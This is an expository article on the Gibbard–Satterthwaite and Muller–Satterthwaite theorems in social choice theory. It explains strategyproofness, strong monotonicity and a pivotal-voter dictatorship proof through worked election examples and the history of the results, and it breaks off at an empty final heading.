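# The Gibbard–Satterthwaite and Muller–Satterthwaite theorems: why strategyproof single-winner voting rules are nearly trivial

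## Voting rules, manipulation and what the two theorems say

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how several people's preferences can be combined into one decision. It concerns elections in which every voter ranks the candidates and a fixed rule picks a single winner from the rankings. If at least three candidates can win and voters may submit any ranking, then either the same voter always decides the result or some voter can sometimes get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite found the theorem independently in the early 1970s. Satterthwaite and Eitan Muller proved a companion theorem that traces the difficulty to a condition on how the winner may change when ballots change.

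Both theorems are related to Kenneth Arrow's older and better-known impossibility theorem of 1951, which concerns methods for turning individual rankings into a complete collective ranking. Often a group doesn't need a complete ranking and, as Demuynck (2026) observes in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, may only need to select the best alternative. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that even this smaller task runs into the same kind of trouble.

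### Terms

An *alternative* is one of the options, and m is the number of alternatives. A *ranking* is a voter's strict order of all the alternatives, meaning an order without ties. The ranking b c a has b at the top and a at the bottom. Three alternatives allow six rankings. A *profile* lists one ranking for each of the n voters, so five voters and three alternatives allow 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles. Both theorems assume that every possible profile can occur, which is called the *unrestricted strict domain* assumption.

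A *voting rule* is a function from profiles to outcomes. Most of the literature uses the term "social choice function" for the same thing. Since it is a function, the same rankings always produce the same outcome, which leaves no room for a coin toss. The rule is *resolute* if it returns exactly one winner at every profile. Plurality, which elects the alternative with the most first places, is not resolute as people usually describe it, because two alternatives can finish level. It becomes resolute once a tie goes to whichever alternative comes first in the alphabet. (Some theorists object to the demand for one winner for just this reason: the alphabet has nothing to do with what voters want.)

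The *range* of a rule is the set of alternatives that win at some profile. A rule that always elects alternative a has the range {a}, and one that holds a majority vote between a and b and ignores c has the range {a, b}. A rule is *onto* if its range contains every alternative, and *unanimous* if it elects an alternative whenever every voter ranks it first. Every unanimous rule is onto, since each alternative wins when everyone ranks it first. But an onto rule need not be unanimous. For example, if a rule elects whatever voter 1 ranks last, any alternative can win, but never when every voter ranks it first.

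Finally, a rule is *dictatorial* if one fixed voter's favourite within the range wins at every profile. The dictator may be an ordinary voter, without force or office, whose ballot happens to be the only one that affects the result. A voter whose favourite wins at most profiles, but not all, is not a dictator.

### An election with five voters

Five voters use plurality to choose among a, b and c, and a tie goes to the earlier letter. Their true rankings are these:

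| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a | b | c |
| 3 and 4 | b | c | a |
| 5 | c | b | a |

If everyone votes honestly, a and b have two first places each, c has one, and a wins on the tie-break. That is the worst result for voter 5, whose true ranking is c b a. If she submits b c a instead, b wins with three first places, and she prefers b to a. She has *manipulated* the rule. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, begins with a three-voter election of the same kind. It uses "manipulation" purely as a technical term for misreporting one's preferences and leaves open whether this is manipulation in the ordinary sense.

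Nobody else in the example can gain alone. Voters 1 and 2 already have their favourite. Voter 3 wants a to lose, but if she puts c first, a and c tie and a wins again. Voters 3 and 4 can gain together by both putting c first. Then c wins with three first places, and both voters prefer c to a. A rule is *group-strategyproof* if no set of voters can change their rankings together so that all of them prefer the new winner. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017), in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*, count a single voter as a group, so this condition also rules out manipulation by individuals.

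The Borda count, a method from eighteenth-century France, can also be manipulated, even though it uses the whole ranking while plurality uses only the top choice. With three alternatives, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. At the profile in the table, b wins with seven points against four each for a and c, and no single voter can get a better result by misreporting. Suppose instead that three voters rank the alternatives a b c and two rank them b c a. The Borda scores are then 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c. If one of the first three voters submits a c b, b drops to 6, the tie goes to a, and she gets her favourite. Under plurality, no single voter could gain by misreporting at this second profile.

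### What strategyproofness requires

A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever get a winner she prefers by submitting a false ranking. In symbols, let f be the rule, P a profile, Pᵢ voter i's ranking in it and P₋ᵢ the rankings of all the others. Then f is strategyproof if, for every profile P, every voter i and every ranking Q,

f(Q, P₋ᵢ) = f(P), or voter i ranks f(P) above f(Q, P₋ᵢ) in Pᵢ.

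Strategyproofness is a demanding condition because it must hold for every profile, every voter and every false ranking. With five voters and three alternatives, there are 7,776 profiles, and each voter has five possible false rankings in each profile, which makes 194,400 comparisons. A rule that fails even one of them is manipulable.

P₋ᵢ stands for any ballots that the others might submit, honest or not, so honesty must be a best reply to all of them. Game theorists call such a strategy *dominant*. Voter 5 has no dominant strategy under plurality. Her false ballot b c a helps her because the others split two and two between a and b. If voters 1 and 2 had put c first, the others would have split two and two between b and c. Her honest ballot would then have elected c, her favourite, and the false one would have elected b. To vote well under plurality she has to guess what the other four will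 do, whereas under a strategyproof rule she would need to know only her own ranking.

Conitzer and Walsh contrast this requirement with a weaker one, under which honesty must be best on average, given a probability distribution over the other voters' preferences. A rule that meets the weaker requirement can still let a voter gain by lying, given the ballots the others actually cast, and it may not meet the requirement under a different distribution.

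Some voting rules are strategyproof. Shah's lecture slides give the two simplest examples: a dictatorship, where the dictator gets her choice by stating it and nobody else has any influence, and a constant rule, where no ballot matters. Majority voting between two alternatives is a less trivial example. A voter can lie only by voting for the alternative she likes less, and the extra vote can never make that alternative lose.

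The most direct reason for a designer to care about manipulation, which Endriss (2024) gives in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, is that the winner may not represent voters' wishes at all when they misreport their preferences. Conitzer and Walsh add several other reasons. A well-liked alternative can lose because each voter expects the others to desert it. Even when no such alternative loses, the ballots don't show how popular the losers really were, which makes it harder to find good candidates next time. People who follow the polls cast more effective ballots than people who don't. Working out how to vote also wastes effort, even if everyone puts in the same amount.

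There is also a theoretical reason, the *revelation principle* of mechanism design (the study of how to set up rules for people who act in their own interest). If each participant in a procedure has a dominant strategy whatever her preferences are, the designer can replace it with a procedure that asks people for their preferences and plays those strategies for them. The outcomes stay the same, and honesty is now a dominant strategy. So a designer who wants people to have dominant strategies loses nothing by considering only procedures in which honesty is one.

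Manipulation can arguably do good, as it does in the five-voter example. Voters prefer b to a by three to two and b to c by four to one. By lying, voter 5 got b elected, the alternative that beats each of the others head to head and would have won a runoff against a. Conitzer and Walsh take this objection seriously, citing Dowding and van Hees, who argued in 2008 that democrats need not worry about manipulation. Conitzer and Walsh reply that such good results depend on what voters expect of each other, and voter 5 helped b because she correctly judged how the votes would split.

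### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Textbooks usually state the theorem for rules that are onto:

> Suppose there are at least three alternatives and every profile of strict rankings is possible. Then every resolute voting rule that is onto and strategyproof is dictatorial.

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny 2001) and *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting* (Salles) both state the theorem in this form. With two voters and three alternatives, there are 36 profiles and three possible winners at each, so there are 3³⁶ resolute rules, about 150 quadrillion. By the theorem, only two of the onto rules are strategyproof: one always elects voter 1's favourite, and the other always elects voter 2's.

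Salles remarks that the onto condition is there for simplicity and is not necessary. The sharper version counts possible winners:

> If voters can submit any profile of strict rankings, then every resolute, strategyproof voting rule with at least three alternatives in its range is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets the alternative she ranks highest among those in the range.

The onto form is the special case in which the range is the whole set of alternatives. The difference matters when some alternative can never win. Suppose a club has four candidates, its statutes disqualify d, and the members choose among a, b and c by plurality while still ranking all four. This rule is not onto, so the onto form does not apply. The more general form does, and it implies that the rule is manipulable. Conitzer and Walsh phrase the theorem as a choice among three defects: with three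 or more alternatives, a resolute rule is dictatorial, bars some alternative from ever winning, or is manipulable. That is correct, but it could be misread to mean that barring one alternative out of ten is enough to make a rule strategyproof. A strategyproof rule without a dictator must bar at least eight of the ten.

Judging by Eichinger's 2009 slides, *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, which share their title with the article they explain, Satterthwaite's original theorem seems to have already had the sharper form. The slides state that, for strict rankings and a range of at least three alternatives, a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is dictatorial. The added direction, that dictatorial rules are strategyproof, is the easy one. Barberà and colleagues also count alternatives in the range, but they let voters rank alternatives as equal.

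A third version, which Demuynck uses, replaces "onto" with "unanimous". Unanimity is generally the stronger assumption, but both versions cover the same strategyproof rules, because Reny proves that every strategyproof rule that is onto is also unanimous. Reny calls unanimity "Pareto efficiency", a term other authors reserve for the stronger condition that an alternative cannot win if there is another that every voter prefers to it.

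The theorem shows only that every non-dictatorial resolute rule with at least three possible winners has at least one profile at which some voter can gain by lying. It does not show how common such profiles are or how easily a voter could recognise one.

### From conjecture to proof

People noticed strategic voting long before anyone had a theory of it. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (Menton and Singh, 2011) recounts a case from the Roman senate of about 105 CE. The senators deciding a murder trial fell into three blocs of nearly equal size, for acquittal, banishment and death. The acquittal bloc, led by Pliny the Younger, was slightly the largest. The customary procedure, a vote on guilt and then one on punishment, would probably have ended in banishment, so Pliny proposed a single vote among all three options. The death bloc, fearing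 an acquittal, voted for banishment. Voter 5 does the same when she gives up on c to stop a.

Early writers on voting relied on voters' honesty to prevent manipulation. Ramon Llull, the thirteenth-century mystic who devised methods for church elections, records that voters had to swear an oath to vote sincerely. When critics pointed out that voters could exploit Jean-Charles de Borda's point system, he replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men." Barberà and colleagues note that Arrow mentioned the issue when he founded the modern theory but did not analyse it.

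The economist William Vickrey came closer in *Utility, Strategy, and Social Decision Rules* (1960), which included a section on strategic misrepresentation of preferences. Menton and Singh quote his remark that methods satisfying two of Arrow's conditions are "also immune to strategy". The conditions were that raising an alternative never harms it and that the collective ranking of two alternatives depends only on how voters rank those two. The remark gives a sufficient condition for immunity. An impossibility theorem needs the converse, that immunity implies Arrow's conditions, because Arrow's theorem produces a dictator only when those conditions hold. Menton and Singh credit Vickrey with conjecturing an equivalence along these lines.

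A year later the philosopher Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson published a paper in *Econometrica* on a different question, the existence of stable outcomes in voting games. Salles reports that they conjectured the later theorem in passing in the paper's first pages, where they wrote that it seemed "unlikely that there is any voting procedure" in which strategic voting never pays. Taken literally this is too strong, since strategic voting never pays under a dictatorship or in a majority vote between two alternatives, and the eventual theorem specified the exceptions exactly.

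The conjecture went unproved for more than ten years. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed it "for all significant systems of voting in which chance plays no role", deriving it from a more general theorem about game forms, which are games without utilities attached to the outcomes. Satterthwaite reached the result independently that same year in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. Satterthwaite (1973), *The Existence of a Strategy Proof Voting Procedure*, is a Northwestern University discussion paper with the same main title as the thesis. A working version of the article that people now cite, Satterthwaite (1974), *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, is dated October 1974, and the *Journal of Economic Theory* published the final text in 1975. By then, according to Eichinger, Satterthwaite had read Gibbard's proof, so the evidence that he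 found the result independently is the thesis, not the article.

### The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem and the two uses of its name

Barberà and colleagues describe two lines of research that grew out of the theorem. In one, theorists accepted that voters would act strategically and studied the resulting games; in the other, they looked for settings where voters' preferences are limited enough for good strategyproof rules to exist. Muller and Satterthwaite (1977), in *The Equivalence of Strong Positive Association and Strategy-Proofness*, took up a more basic matter, namely what kind of rule a strategyproof rule is. Their answer uses *strong monotonicity*, the condition that the winner stays the winner as long as, for every voter, everything ranked below it remains below it:

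> Let every profile of strict rankings be possible. Then a resolute voting rule is strategyproof if and only if it is strongly monotonic.

Muller and Satterthwaite called the condition "strong positive association", and many economists now call it Maskin monotonicity. Muller (1982), in *Stability of Aggregation Procedures, Ultrafilters, and Simple Games*, states the 1977 theorem only as the equivalence between this condition and strategyproofness. Klaus and Bochet, in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, also use the name "Muller–Satterthwaite theorem" for this equivalence.

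Other authors attach the name to a different statement:

> If there are at least three alternatives and every profile of strict rankings is possible, then every resolute voting rule that is unanimous and strongly monotonic is dictatorial.

Reny proves this and calls it "a version of" the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem. *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice Theory* (2014) uses the name for the dictatorship statement without qualification. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) does the same, and separately states a link between monotonicity and strategyproofness as a well-known fact, citing the 1977 article.

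The equivalence between strategyproofness and strong monotonicity holds for any number of alternatives and does not involve a dictator. For example, a majority vote between two alternatives has both properties. The dictatorship statement requires at least three alternatives and does not involve misreporting. Together, the two statements imply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof rule is strongly monotonic by the equivalence, and if it is onto, it is also unanimous. With three or more alternatives, the dictatorship statement then implies that one of the voters is a dictator.

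## Strong monotonicity and why it is the same as strategyproofness

Theorists use "monotonicity" for several conditions on how the winner may change when ballots change. The ordinary condition, which is easy to accept, is that if a voter raises the winner in her ranking and changes nothing else, the winner still wins. Plurality and the Borda count, with ties broken alphabetically, both satisfy it because raising an alternative never lowers its score or raises a rival's.

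Some well-known rules, such as instant-runoff voting, fail even this test. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, transfers its ballots to the voters' next choices, and repeats until one alternative has a majority. Suppose six voters rank a b c, five rank c a b, four rank b c a and two rank b a c. Alternative c is eliminated first, its five ballots transfer to a, and a beats b by eleven to six. If the two b a c voters now move a to the top, b has only four first places and is eliminated instead of c. Those four ballots transfer to c, which beats a by nine to eight, so a loses because two voters ranked it higher.

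Strong monotonicity covers many more changes than ordinary monotonicity does. For a ranking Q, let L(x, Q) be the set of alternatives below x in Q, which economists call the *lower contour set* of x. A resolute rule f is strongly monotonic if, for all profiles P and P′,

f(P) = x and L(x, Pᵢ) ⊆ L(x, P′ᵢ) for every voter i together imply f(P′) = x.

Voters may reorder the alternatives below x, reorder those above x, and move alternatives from above x to below it, but they may not move any from below x to above it. Klaus and Bochet call the resulting P′ a "monotonic transformation" of P at x. Suppose that a wins and some voter's ranking is b a c d. Ordinary monotonicity covers only the change to a b c d, while strong monotonicity covers seven changes, since eight of the 24 possible rankings keep c and d below a and one of those is her current ranking.

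Plurality is not strongly monotonic. In the five-voter example, when voter 5 changes her ranking from c b a to b c a, the winner changes from a to b. She ranks a last both times and the other four rankings stay the same, so no voter has moved any candidate above a. A strongly monotonic rule would therefore still elect a.

The condition goes by different names. Reny writes "monotonic", as does *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002), which uses "strongly monotonic" for a different and more demanding condition. *Domains of social choice functions on which coalition strategy-proofness and Maskin monotonicity* (Takamiya, 2006) uses a definition in which only one voter changes her ranking. This definition is equivalent, because a change by many voters can be made one voter at a time, and x still wins after each step.

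### Both directions of the equivalence

Suppose first that a rule is strategyproof and elects a at profile P. Let P′ be a profile in which every voter still has below a everything that she had below it in P. Now replace the rankings in P by those in P′, one voter at a time. If a ever stops winning, there is a first voter whose change makes it lose. Call her old ranking Q, her new ranking Q′ and the new winner b. Endriss separates two cases:

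- If b is above a in Q, a voter whose true ranking is Q can submit Q′ and get b, which she prefers to a.
- If a is above b in Q, then a is also above b in Q′, because nothing has moved from below a to above it. A voter whose true ranking is Q′ can therefore submit Q and get a, which she prefers to b.

Rankings have no ties, so these are the only two cases. In both, some voter can gain by lying, which contradicts strategyproofness. So *a* keeps winning, and the rule is strongly monotonic.

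Both cases occur in the previous section's elections. Voter 5's manipulation under plurality is an example of the first, because b is above a in her old ranking and she therefore gains at the old profile. The Borda manipulation, taken in reverse, is an example of the second. When the voter's ranking changes from her false ballot a c b to her true ranking a b c, every candidate below a stays below it, but the winner changes from a to b. She prefers a to b in both rankings, so she gains at the new profile by submitting her old ballot.

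For the converse, suppose that a rule is strongly monotonic but that a voter can manipulate it. Her true ranking, Q, places b above a. Submitting Q makes a win, while submitting a false ranking, Q′, makes b win. Klaus and Bochet give a short direct proof, in a more general setting, that this is impossible. For voting rules, their proof uses a third ranking, R, which has b first, a second and the rest in any order. With everyone else's ballot fixed throughout, the question is who wins if she submits R.

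Changing the honest ranking Q to R raises nothing above a, because only b is above a in R and b was already above a in Q. Since a wins when she submits Q, strong monotonicity implies that a also wins when she submits R. Changing the false ranking Q′ to R raises nothing above b, because b is first in R. Since b wins when she submits Q′, b also wins when she submits R. But a resolute rule cannot have two winners at the same profile, so no such manipulation exists.

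For voter 5, Q is c b a, Q′ is b c a and R is b a c. Under plurality b wins if she submits R, which agrees with the second comparison. The first comparison fails, because a has moved up past c and still loses.

The first direction requires only that rankings have no ties. The second requires R to be a ranking that voters can have, which is guaranteed on the unrestricted strict domain but not on some smaller domains.

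### Groups of voters

The second proof works for groups with almost no change. Suppose the members of a group all prefer b to a and can change the winner from a to b by misreporting together. Now let each member rank b first and a second. Nothing has risen above a compared with the honest profile, so a wins. Nothing has risen above b compared with the dishonest profile, so b wins too, which is impossible. Every strongly monotonic rule is therefore group-strategyproof. A group-strategyproof rule is also strategyproof, and a strategyproof rule is strongly monotonic by the first proof, so the three conditions are equivalent on the unrestricted strict domain. Maskin and Sjostrom credit the step from strong monotonicity to groups to a 1979 paper by Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, who proved it for any "rich" domain, which roughly means one where compromise rankings like R are available.

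If no individual can manipulate a rule, no group can either. In the five-voter example, voters 3 and 4 can get c elected together, although neither can gain alone. This is consistent with the equivalence, which implies only that some voter can gain alone at some profile, not necessarily this one. For example, if voter 3's true ranking is c b a instead, then a and c have two first places each, a wins on the tie-break, and voter 4 can elect c by herself.

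Splitting a group's manipulation this way doesn't always produce an individual one. As the members of a larger group change their ballots one after another, the winner may go from a to d to e to b. Each change may give the voter who makes it a winner she likes less than the one before, even though everyone in the group prefers b to a. The proof avoids these intermediate winners by having every member rank b first and a second.

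Authors also disagree about what counts as a gain for a group. Barberà and colleagues, like Maskin and Sjostrom, count a joint misreport as a manipulation only if every member prefers the new winner. Takamiya also counts it if some members prefer the new outcome and the others are no worse off. The second definition generally makes group strategyproofness a stricter requirement, because it also counts manipulations by groups with indifferent members. The two definitions are equivalent when rankings are strict. If the winner stays the same, nobody gains. If it changes from a to b, every voter ranks one above the other, so a member who is no worse off is better off.

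Indifferent helpers do matter when people divide goods and care only about their own share. In one of Klaus and Bochet's examples, person 1 always receives the same bundle, but her reported preferences determine whether person 2 or person 3 receives everything else. She cannot gain by lying, and nobody else's report affects the outcome, so the rule is strategyproof. She also loses nothing by lying to help person 2, so the two can manipulate the rule together under Takamiya's definition but not under the other. Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, treat voting as the special allocation problem in which everyone must receive the same object. Strategyproofness then implies group-strategyproofness. In an election with strict rankings, every voter cares about any change of winner, so no voter can be in person 1's position.

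### Muller's note of 1982

The original version of this condition, strong positive association, compares profiles rival by rival instead of voter by voter, as Muller restates it in his 1982 note. Let V(x, y, P) be the set of voters who prefer x to y in profile P. If x wins at P, and V(x, y, P′) contains everyone in V(x, y, P) for every rival y, then x wins at P′. The two versions are equivalent because both apply to every change of profile except those in which some voter moves an alternative from below x to above it.

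Muller wrote the note in reply to an article of 1981 by Batteau, Blin and Monjardet. They had shown that strategyproofness is equivalent to a condition that mentions only one rival:

> If x wins at P, and everyone who prefers x to y in P also prefers x to y in P′, then y does not win at P′.

They also claimed that their condition differed from strong positive association. Muller pointed out that the two had to be equivalent, because each was equivalent to strategyproofness. He then gave a direct proof.

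The one-rival condition implies strong monotonicity because, if no voter has lifted any rival above x, the condition excludes every rival, so x still wins. For the converse, suppose that a strongly monotonic rule elects x at P and a different alternative y at P′, although everyone who preferred x to y in P still does in P′. Let P″ be the profile obtained from P′ by moving x and y to the top two places of every ranking without changing their order. From P′ to P″, nothing rises above y, so y wins at P″. From P to P″, only y could have risen above x, and by assumption it did not do so for any voter. So x also wins at P″, which is a contradiction.

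The one-rival condition looks weaker than strong positive association in one way, because it prevents y from winning but does not guarantee that x wins. It looks stronger in another, because it applies even if voters have lifted every alternative except y above x. Its contrapositive is perhaps the clearest description of a strategyproof rule: *the winner can change from x to y only if at least one voter who preferred x to y now prefers y to x.* Plurality violates this in the five-voter example, where voter 5's change of ballot replaces a with b even though voters 1 and 2 prefer a to b throughout and the other three prefer b to a throughout.

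The result about groups also follows almost immediately from this form. If every member of a group honestly prefers b to a, then every voter who honestly prefers a to b is outside the group and submits the same ballot as before. No voter has switched from ranking a above b to ranking b above a, so the group cannot change the winner from a to b.

Takamiya also attributes the equivalence for groups to Muller and Satterthwaite's 1977 article, reasoning that strategyproofness and group strategyproofness coincide on this domain.

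### Maskin's route to the condition

Maskin monotonicity is named after Eric Maskin, who was studying a different problem. He asked which rules a designer can carry out through a game when the players know each other's preferences but the designer does not. A *Nash equilibrium* of the game is a combination of moves in which each player's move is a best reply to the others'. The designer wants every Nash equilibrium to produce the outcome the rule prescribes.

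Suppose such a game exists and some equilibrium produces x when the players' preferences are P. Each player must rank x above any other outcome she could bring about by changing only her own move, or she would change it. Now let preferences change to P′ so that every outcome a player ranked below x stays below it in her ranking. Those other outcomes are still worse than x for her, so the same moves are still an equilibrium and still produce x. Since the game carries out the rule, the rule must choose x at P′, which makes it strongly monotonic.

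Maskin circulated the result as a working paper in 1977, the year of Muller and Satterthwaite's article, and published it as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* in 1999. He also proved a partial converse. With three or more voters, a monotonic rule can be carried out in this way if it also satisfies "no veto power", which means an alternative wins whenever all voters, or all but one, rank it first.

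For resolute rules on the unrestricted strict domain, every rule that a designer can implement in Nash equilibrium is also strategyproof. Nash equilibrium demands less of players, since each needs only a best reply to what the others actually do, rather than a move that is best whatever they do. But any rule implemented this way must be strongly monotonic, and on this domain strong monotonicity implies strategyproofness, so the designer could simply ask voters for their rankings.

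### Checking a rule without mentioning motives

Strategyproofness is a condition about incentives. Applying it means treating one ballot as the voter's true ranking and another as a lie, then judging the two winners by the true ranking. Strong monotonicity only relates the winners at two profiles, so anyone who knows the rule can check it without assuming anything about what voters want, what they know or whether they are honest. It is also easier to use in proofs, because it can determine exactly who wins after a ballot changes, and the new profile can then be the starting point for another change. Strategyproofness implies only that the new winner is no better for the voter whose ballot changed.

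The equivalence also saves computation. With five voters and three alternatives, a direct check of group-strategyproofness compares every profile with every other, which takes 60,458,400 comparisons. Checking individual strategyproofness takes 194,400. Takamiya shows that if each of n voters has at most c possible rankings, the number of checks is of the order 2ⁿc²ⁿ for group-strategyproofness, counting each group separately, and ncⁿ⁺¹ for strong monotonicity. Most of this saving comes from considering one voter at a time, which a check of individual strategyproofness also does. Strong monotonicity is therefore most useful as a test in problems such as the assignment of houses, where it is still equivalent to group-strategyproofness but individual strategyproofness is weaker.

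In voting, considering only smaller changes leaves much less to check. *More on Resolute Procedures* (2005), a chapter of the book *Social Choice and the Mathematics of Manipulation*, discusses a condition called down-monotonicity. In its weakest form, the winner stays the same if one voter moves one losing alternative down one place. This condition is also equivalent to strategyproofness. To see why it implies strong monotonicity, suppose a voter changes their ranking without raising anything above the winner x. The voter can make the change by repeatedly swapping neighbours, each time reversing a pair that the old and new rankings order differently. No swap moves x down, because everything that was below x at the start is below it at the end. Each swap therefore moves a loser down one place, and x wins throughout.

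With ten alternatives, each voter has 3,628,799 false rankings at each profile, but at most nine ways to move a loser down one place. The number of profiles still grows exponentially with the number of voters, so checking every profile is feasible only for small elections.

### Why the condition is so demanding

When a loser moves down one place in a voter's ranking, it swaps with either the winner or another loser. If it swaps with the winner, the winner moves up and ordinary monotonicity already applies. So strong monotonicity only adds the requirement that swapping two adjacent losers in a voter's ranking must not change the result.

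This additional requirement excludes most familiar rules. Plurality fails it when voter 5 swaps two losing alternatives, and Borda fails it in the same way when the earlier manipulation is reversed. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative with the best record in head-to-head majority contests, also fails.

Klaus and Bochet find the condition appealing in itself, and it does sound fair if one considers only the winner, which has not dropped below any rival on any ballot. But voters may have reordered the rivals. When voter 5 moves b above c, b gets a third first place. Under any method that measures support across the whole electorate, that is a good reason for b to overtake a, but a strongly monotonic rule must ignore it.

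Strong monotonicity conflicts with even a weak form of majority rule. With three voters and three alternatives, no strongly monotonic rule always elects an alternative that a majority ranks first. To see this, suppose the voters rank a b c, b c a and c a b. If the rule elects a, the second voter can swap b and c. Both are above a in her ranking, so a must still win, although two of the three voters now rank c first. Similarly, if the rule elects b, the third voter can swap c and a, and b must still win although two voters now rank a first. If it elects c, the first voter can swap a and b, and c must still win although two voters now rank b first.

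The condition also links the winners at profiles that have little in common. Suppose that a strongly monotonic rule elects a at the profile of the five-voter example, as plurality does. Voters 1 and 2 rank a first there, and the other three rank it last. Voters 3, 4 and 5 have nothing below a, so they can change to any ranking without lifting anything above it. Voters 1 and 2 only have to keep a first. So a must win at 2 × 2 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 864 of the 7,776 profiles, even if the other three voters all rank c first. Two voters out of five can therefore impose a on everyone else, and if all three alternatives can win, the same kind of reasoning eventually shows that one of the two can do so alone.

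## From strong monotonicity to a dictator, and the full list of surviving rules

The dictatorship statement of the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that the rule is unanimous, while the usual statement of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes only that it is onto. For strongly monotonic rules, the two assumptions are equivalent. If the rule is onto, a wins at some profile. If the voters then change to any rankings with a at the top, no alternative has risen above a, so a still wins. The same argument applies to every other alternative, so the rule is unanimous.

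It follows that b cannot win if every voter prefers c to b. Suppose b did win. If every voter then moved c to the top, nothing would rise above b, since c was already above it. So b would still win even though everyone ranked c first, which contradicts unanimity. The proof below uses this stronger condition once, in its key step.

### The pivotal-voter proof

Reny adapts a device that John Geanakoplos had used to prove Arrow's theorem. One alternative rises to the top of the ballots, voter by voter, until the result changes. The voter whose ballot changes it turns out to be the dictator. With three voters and three alternatives, the whole argument fits into seven profiles:

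| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a c b | a c b | a c b | a |
| 2 | b a c | a b c | a c b | a |
| 3 | b a c | b a c | a c b | b |
| 4 | b c a | b a c | c a b | b |
| 5 | b c a | a b c | c a b | a |
| 6 | c b a | a c b | c a b | a |
| 7 | c b a | a c b | c b a | a |

At profile 1, everyone ranks a first and b last, and a wins by unanimity. We now raise b one place at a time to the top of voter 1's ranking, then voter 2's, then voter 3's. If a is winning, strong monotonicity ensures that a still wins after any move that leaves b below a on that ballot. When b passes a, the winner either stays a or becomes b, because the winner can change from a to another alternative only if some voter newly prefers that alternative to a, and b is the only such alternative. At the end everyone ranks b first, so b wins by unanimity. The winner must therefore change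 from a to b when b passes a on some voter's ballot. Suppose that this pivotal voter is voter 2. Profiles 2 and 3 show the ballots just before and just after b passes a in her ranking.

So far voter 2 has no special power. She is also pivotal under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, but only because voter 1 already supports b and voter 3 still supports a. The rest of the proof removes the other two voters' support for a and shows that a still wins.

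Strong monotonicity does not directly determine the winner when a moves down, so the proof goes through profiles where b wins, starting with profile 3. Voters 1 and 3 each move a below c, giving profile 4. This leaves b first on voter 1's ballot and last on voter 3's, so nothing rises above b, and b still wins. Profile 5 is the same as profile 4 except that voter 2 again ranks a above b. Only a has risen above b, so the winner is a or b. If b won, voters 1 and 3 could undo their changes without raising anything above b, and b would win at profile 2. But a wins at profile 2, so a must also win at profile 5.

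Voter 1 now ranks a last, but voter 3 still prefers a to b. If voter 3 swapped them now, b might win, so the proof first uses the third alternative, c. Voters 1 and 2 swap b and c. Voter 1 ranks both above a and voter 2 ranks both below a, so a still wins at profile 6. Then voter 3 swaps a and b. Only b has gained on a, so the winner at profile 7 is a or b. But every voter now prefers c to b, so b cannot win, and the winner is a.

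At profile 7, voter 2 ranks a first and the other two rank it last. Changing to any other profile in which voter 2 ranks a first raises nothing above a, because voter 2 still has it on top and the others had nothing below it to raise. So a wins whenever voter 2 ranks it first, however the others vote.

The choice of a was arbitrary, so for every alternative, some voter can impose it by ranking it first. This must be the same voter for every alternative. If voter 2 could impose a and voter 3 could impose b, the rule would have to elect both when voter 2 ranked a first and voter 3 ranked b first, but a resolute rule elects only one. Voter 2 is therefore a dictator.

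With more voters, those who come before the pivotal voter change their ballots as voter 1 does, and those who come after change theirs as voter 3 does. Extra alternatives make the rankings longer but don't affect the argument.

### What each assumption contributes

With only two alternatives, the proof stops at profile 5. Without c, the ballots are b a, a b and a b, and a wins by two votes to one under majority rule. If voter 3 switches, b wins even though voter 2 prefers a, so voter 2 is not a dictator. Ruling out b would require a third alternative that everyone prefers to it.

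Plurality picks the same winners as the table through profile 5, where each alternative has one first place and a wins on the tie-break. In profile 6, voter 1 moves c above b, so c has two first places and wins. But voter 1 ranks a last in both profiles, so strong monotonicity requires that a still win.

Unanimity determines the winner at profile 1, guarantees that b eventually wins as it rises, and excludes b at profile 7. The unrestricted strict domain ensures that all seven profiles can occur. If voters could not rank c between a and b, for example, profiles 6 and 7 would be impossible and this proof would fail, though another might work. The proof also requires a finite number of voters, because otherwise raising b on one ballot at a time might never bring it to the top of them all.

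Reny points out that strategyproofness could replace strong monotonicity at every step. The advantage of proving the theorem for strongly monotonic rules first is that it then applies to other problems where the same condition appears.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as a corollary

The onto form of the theorem now follows. A resolute rule that is strategyproof and onto is strongly monotonic and unanimous, so with three or more alternatives it has a dictator.

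The sharper version of the theorem, which counts only the alternatives in the range, takes one more step. In the club whose statutes disqualify d, members still rank all four candidates, but a strategyproof rule must ignore where they rank d. It cannot, for instance, break ties in favour of a whenever voter 1 ranks d last. Suppose x wins at one profile, and at another every voter orders the possible winners the same way. Under a strategyproof rule, the winner can change from x to y only if some voter who preferred x to y now prefers y to x. No voter has made that switch for any possible winner y, so x still wins.

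The club can therefore delete d from every ballot without changing any result. The resulting rule for a, b and c is strategyproof and each of the three can win under it, so one member is a dictator over them. The same deletion works for any number of excluded alternatives, as long as at least three can still win.

### Rules that a game can carry out in Nash equilibrium

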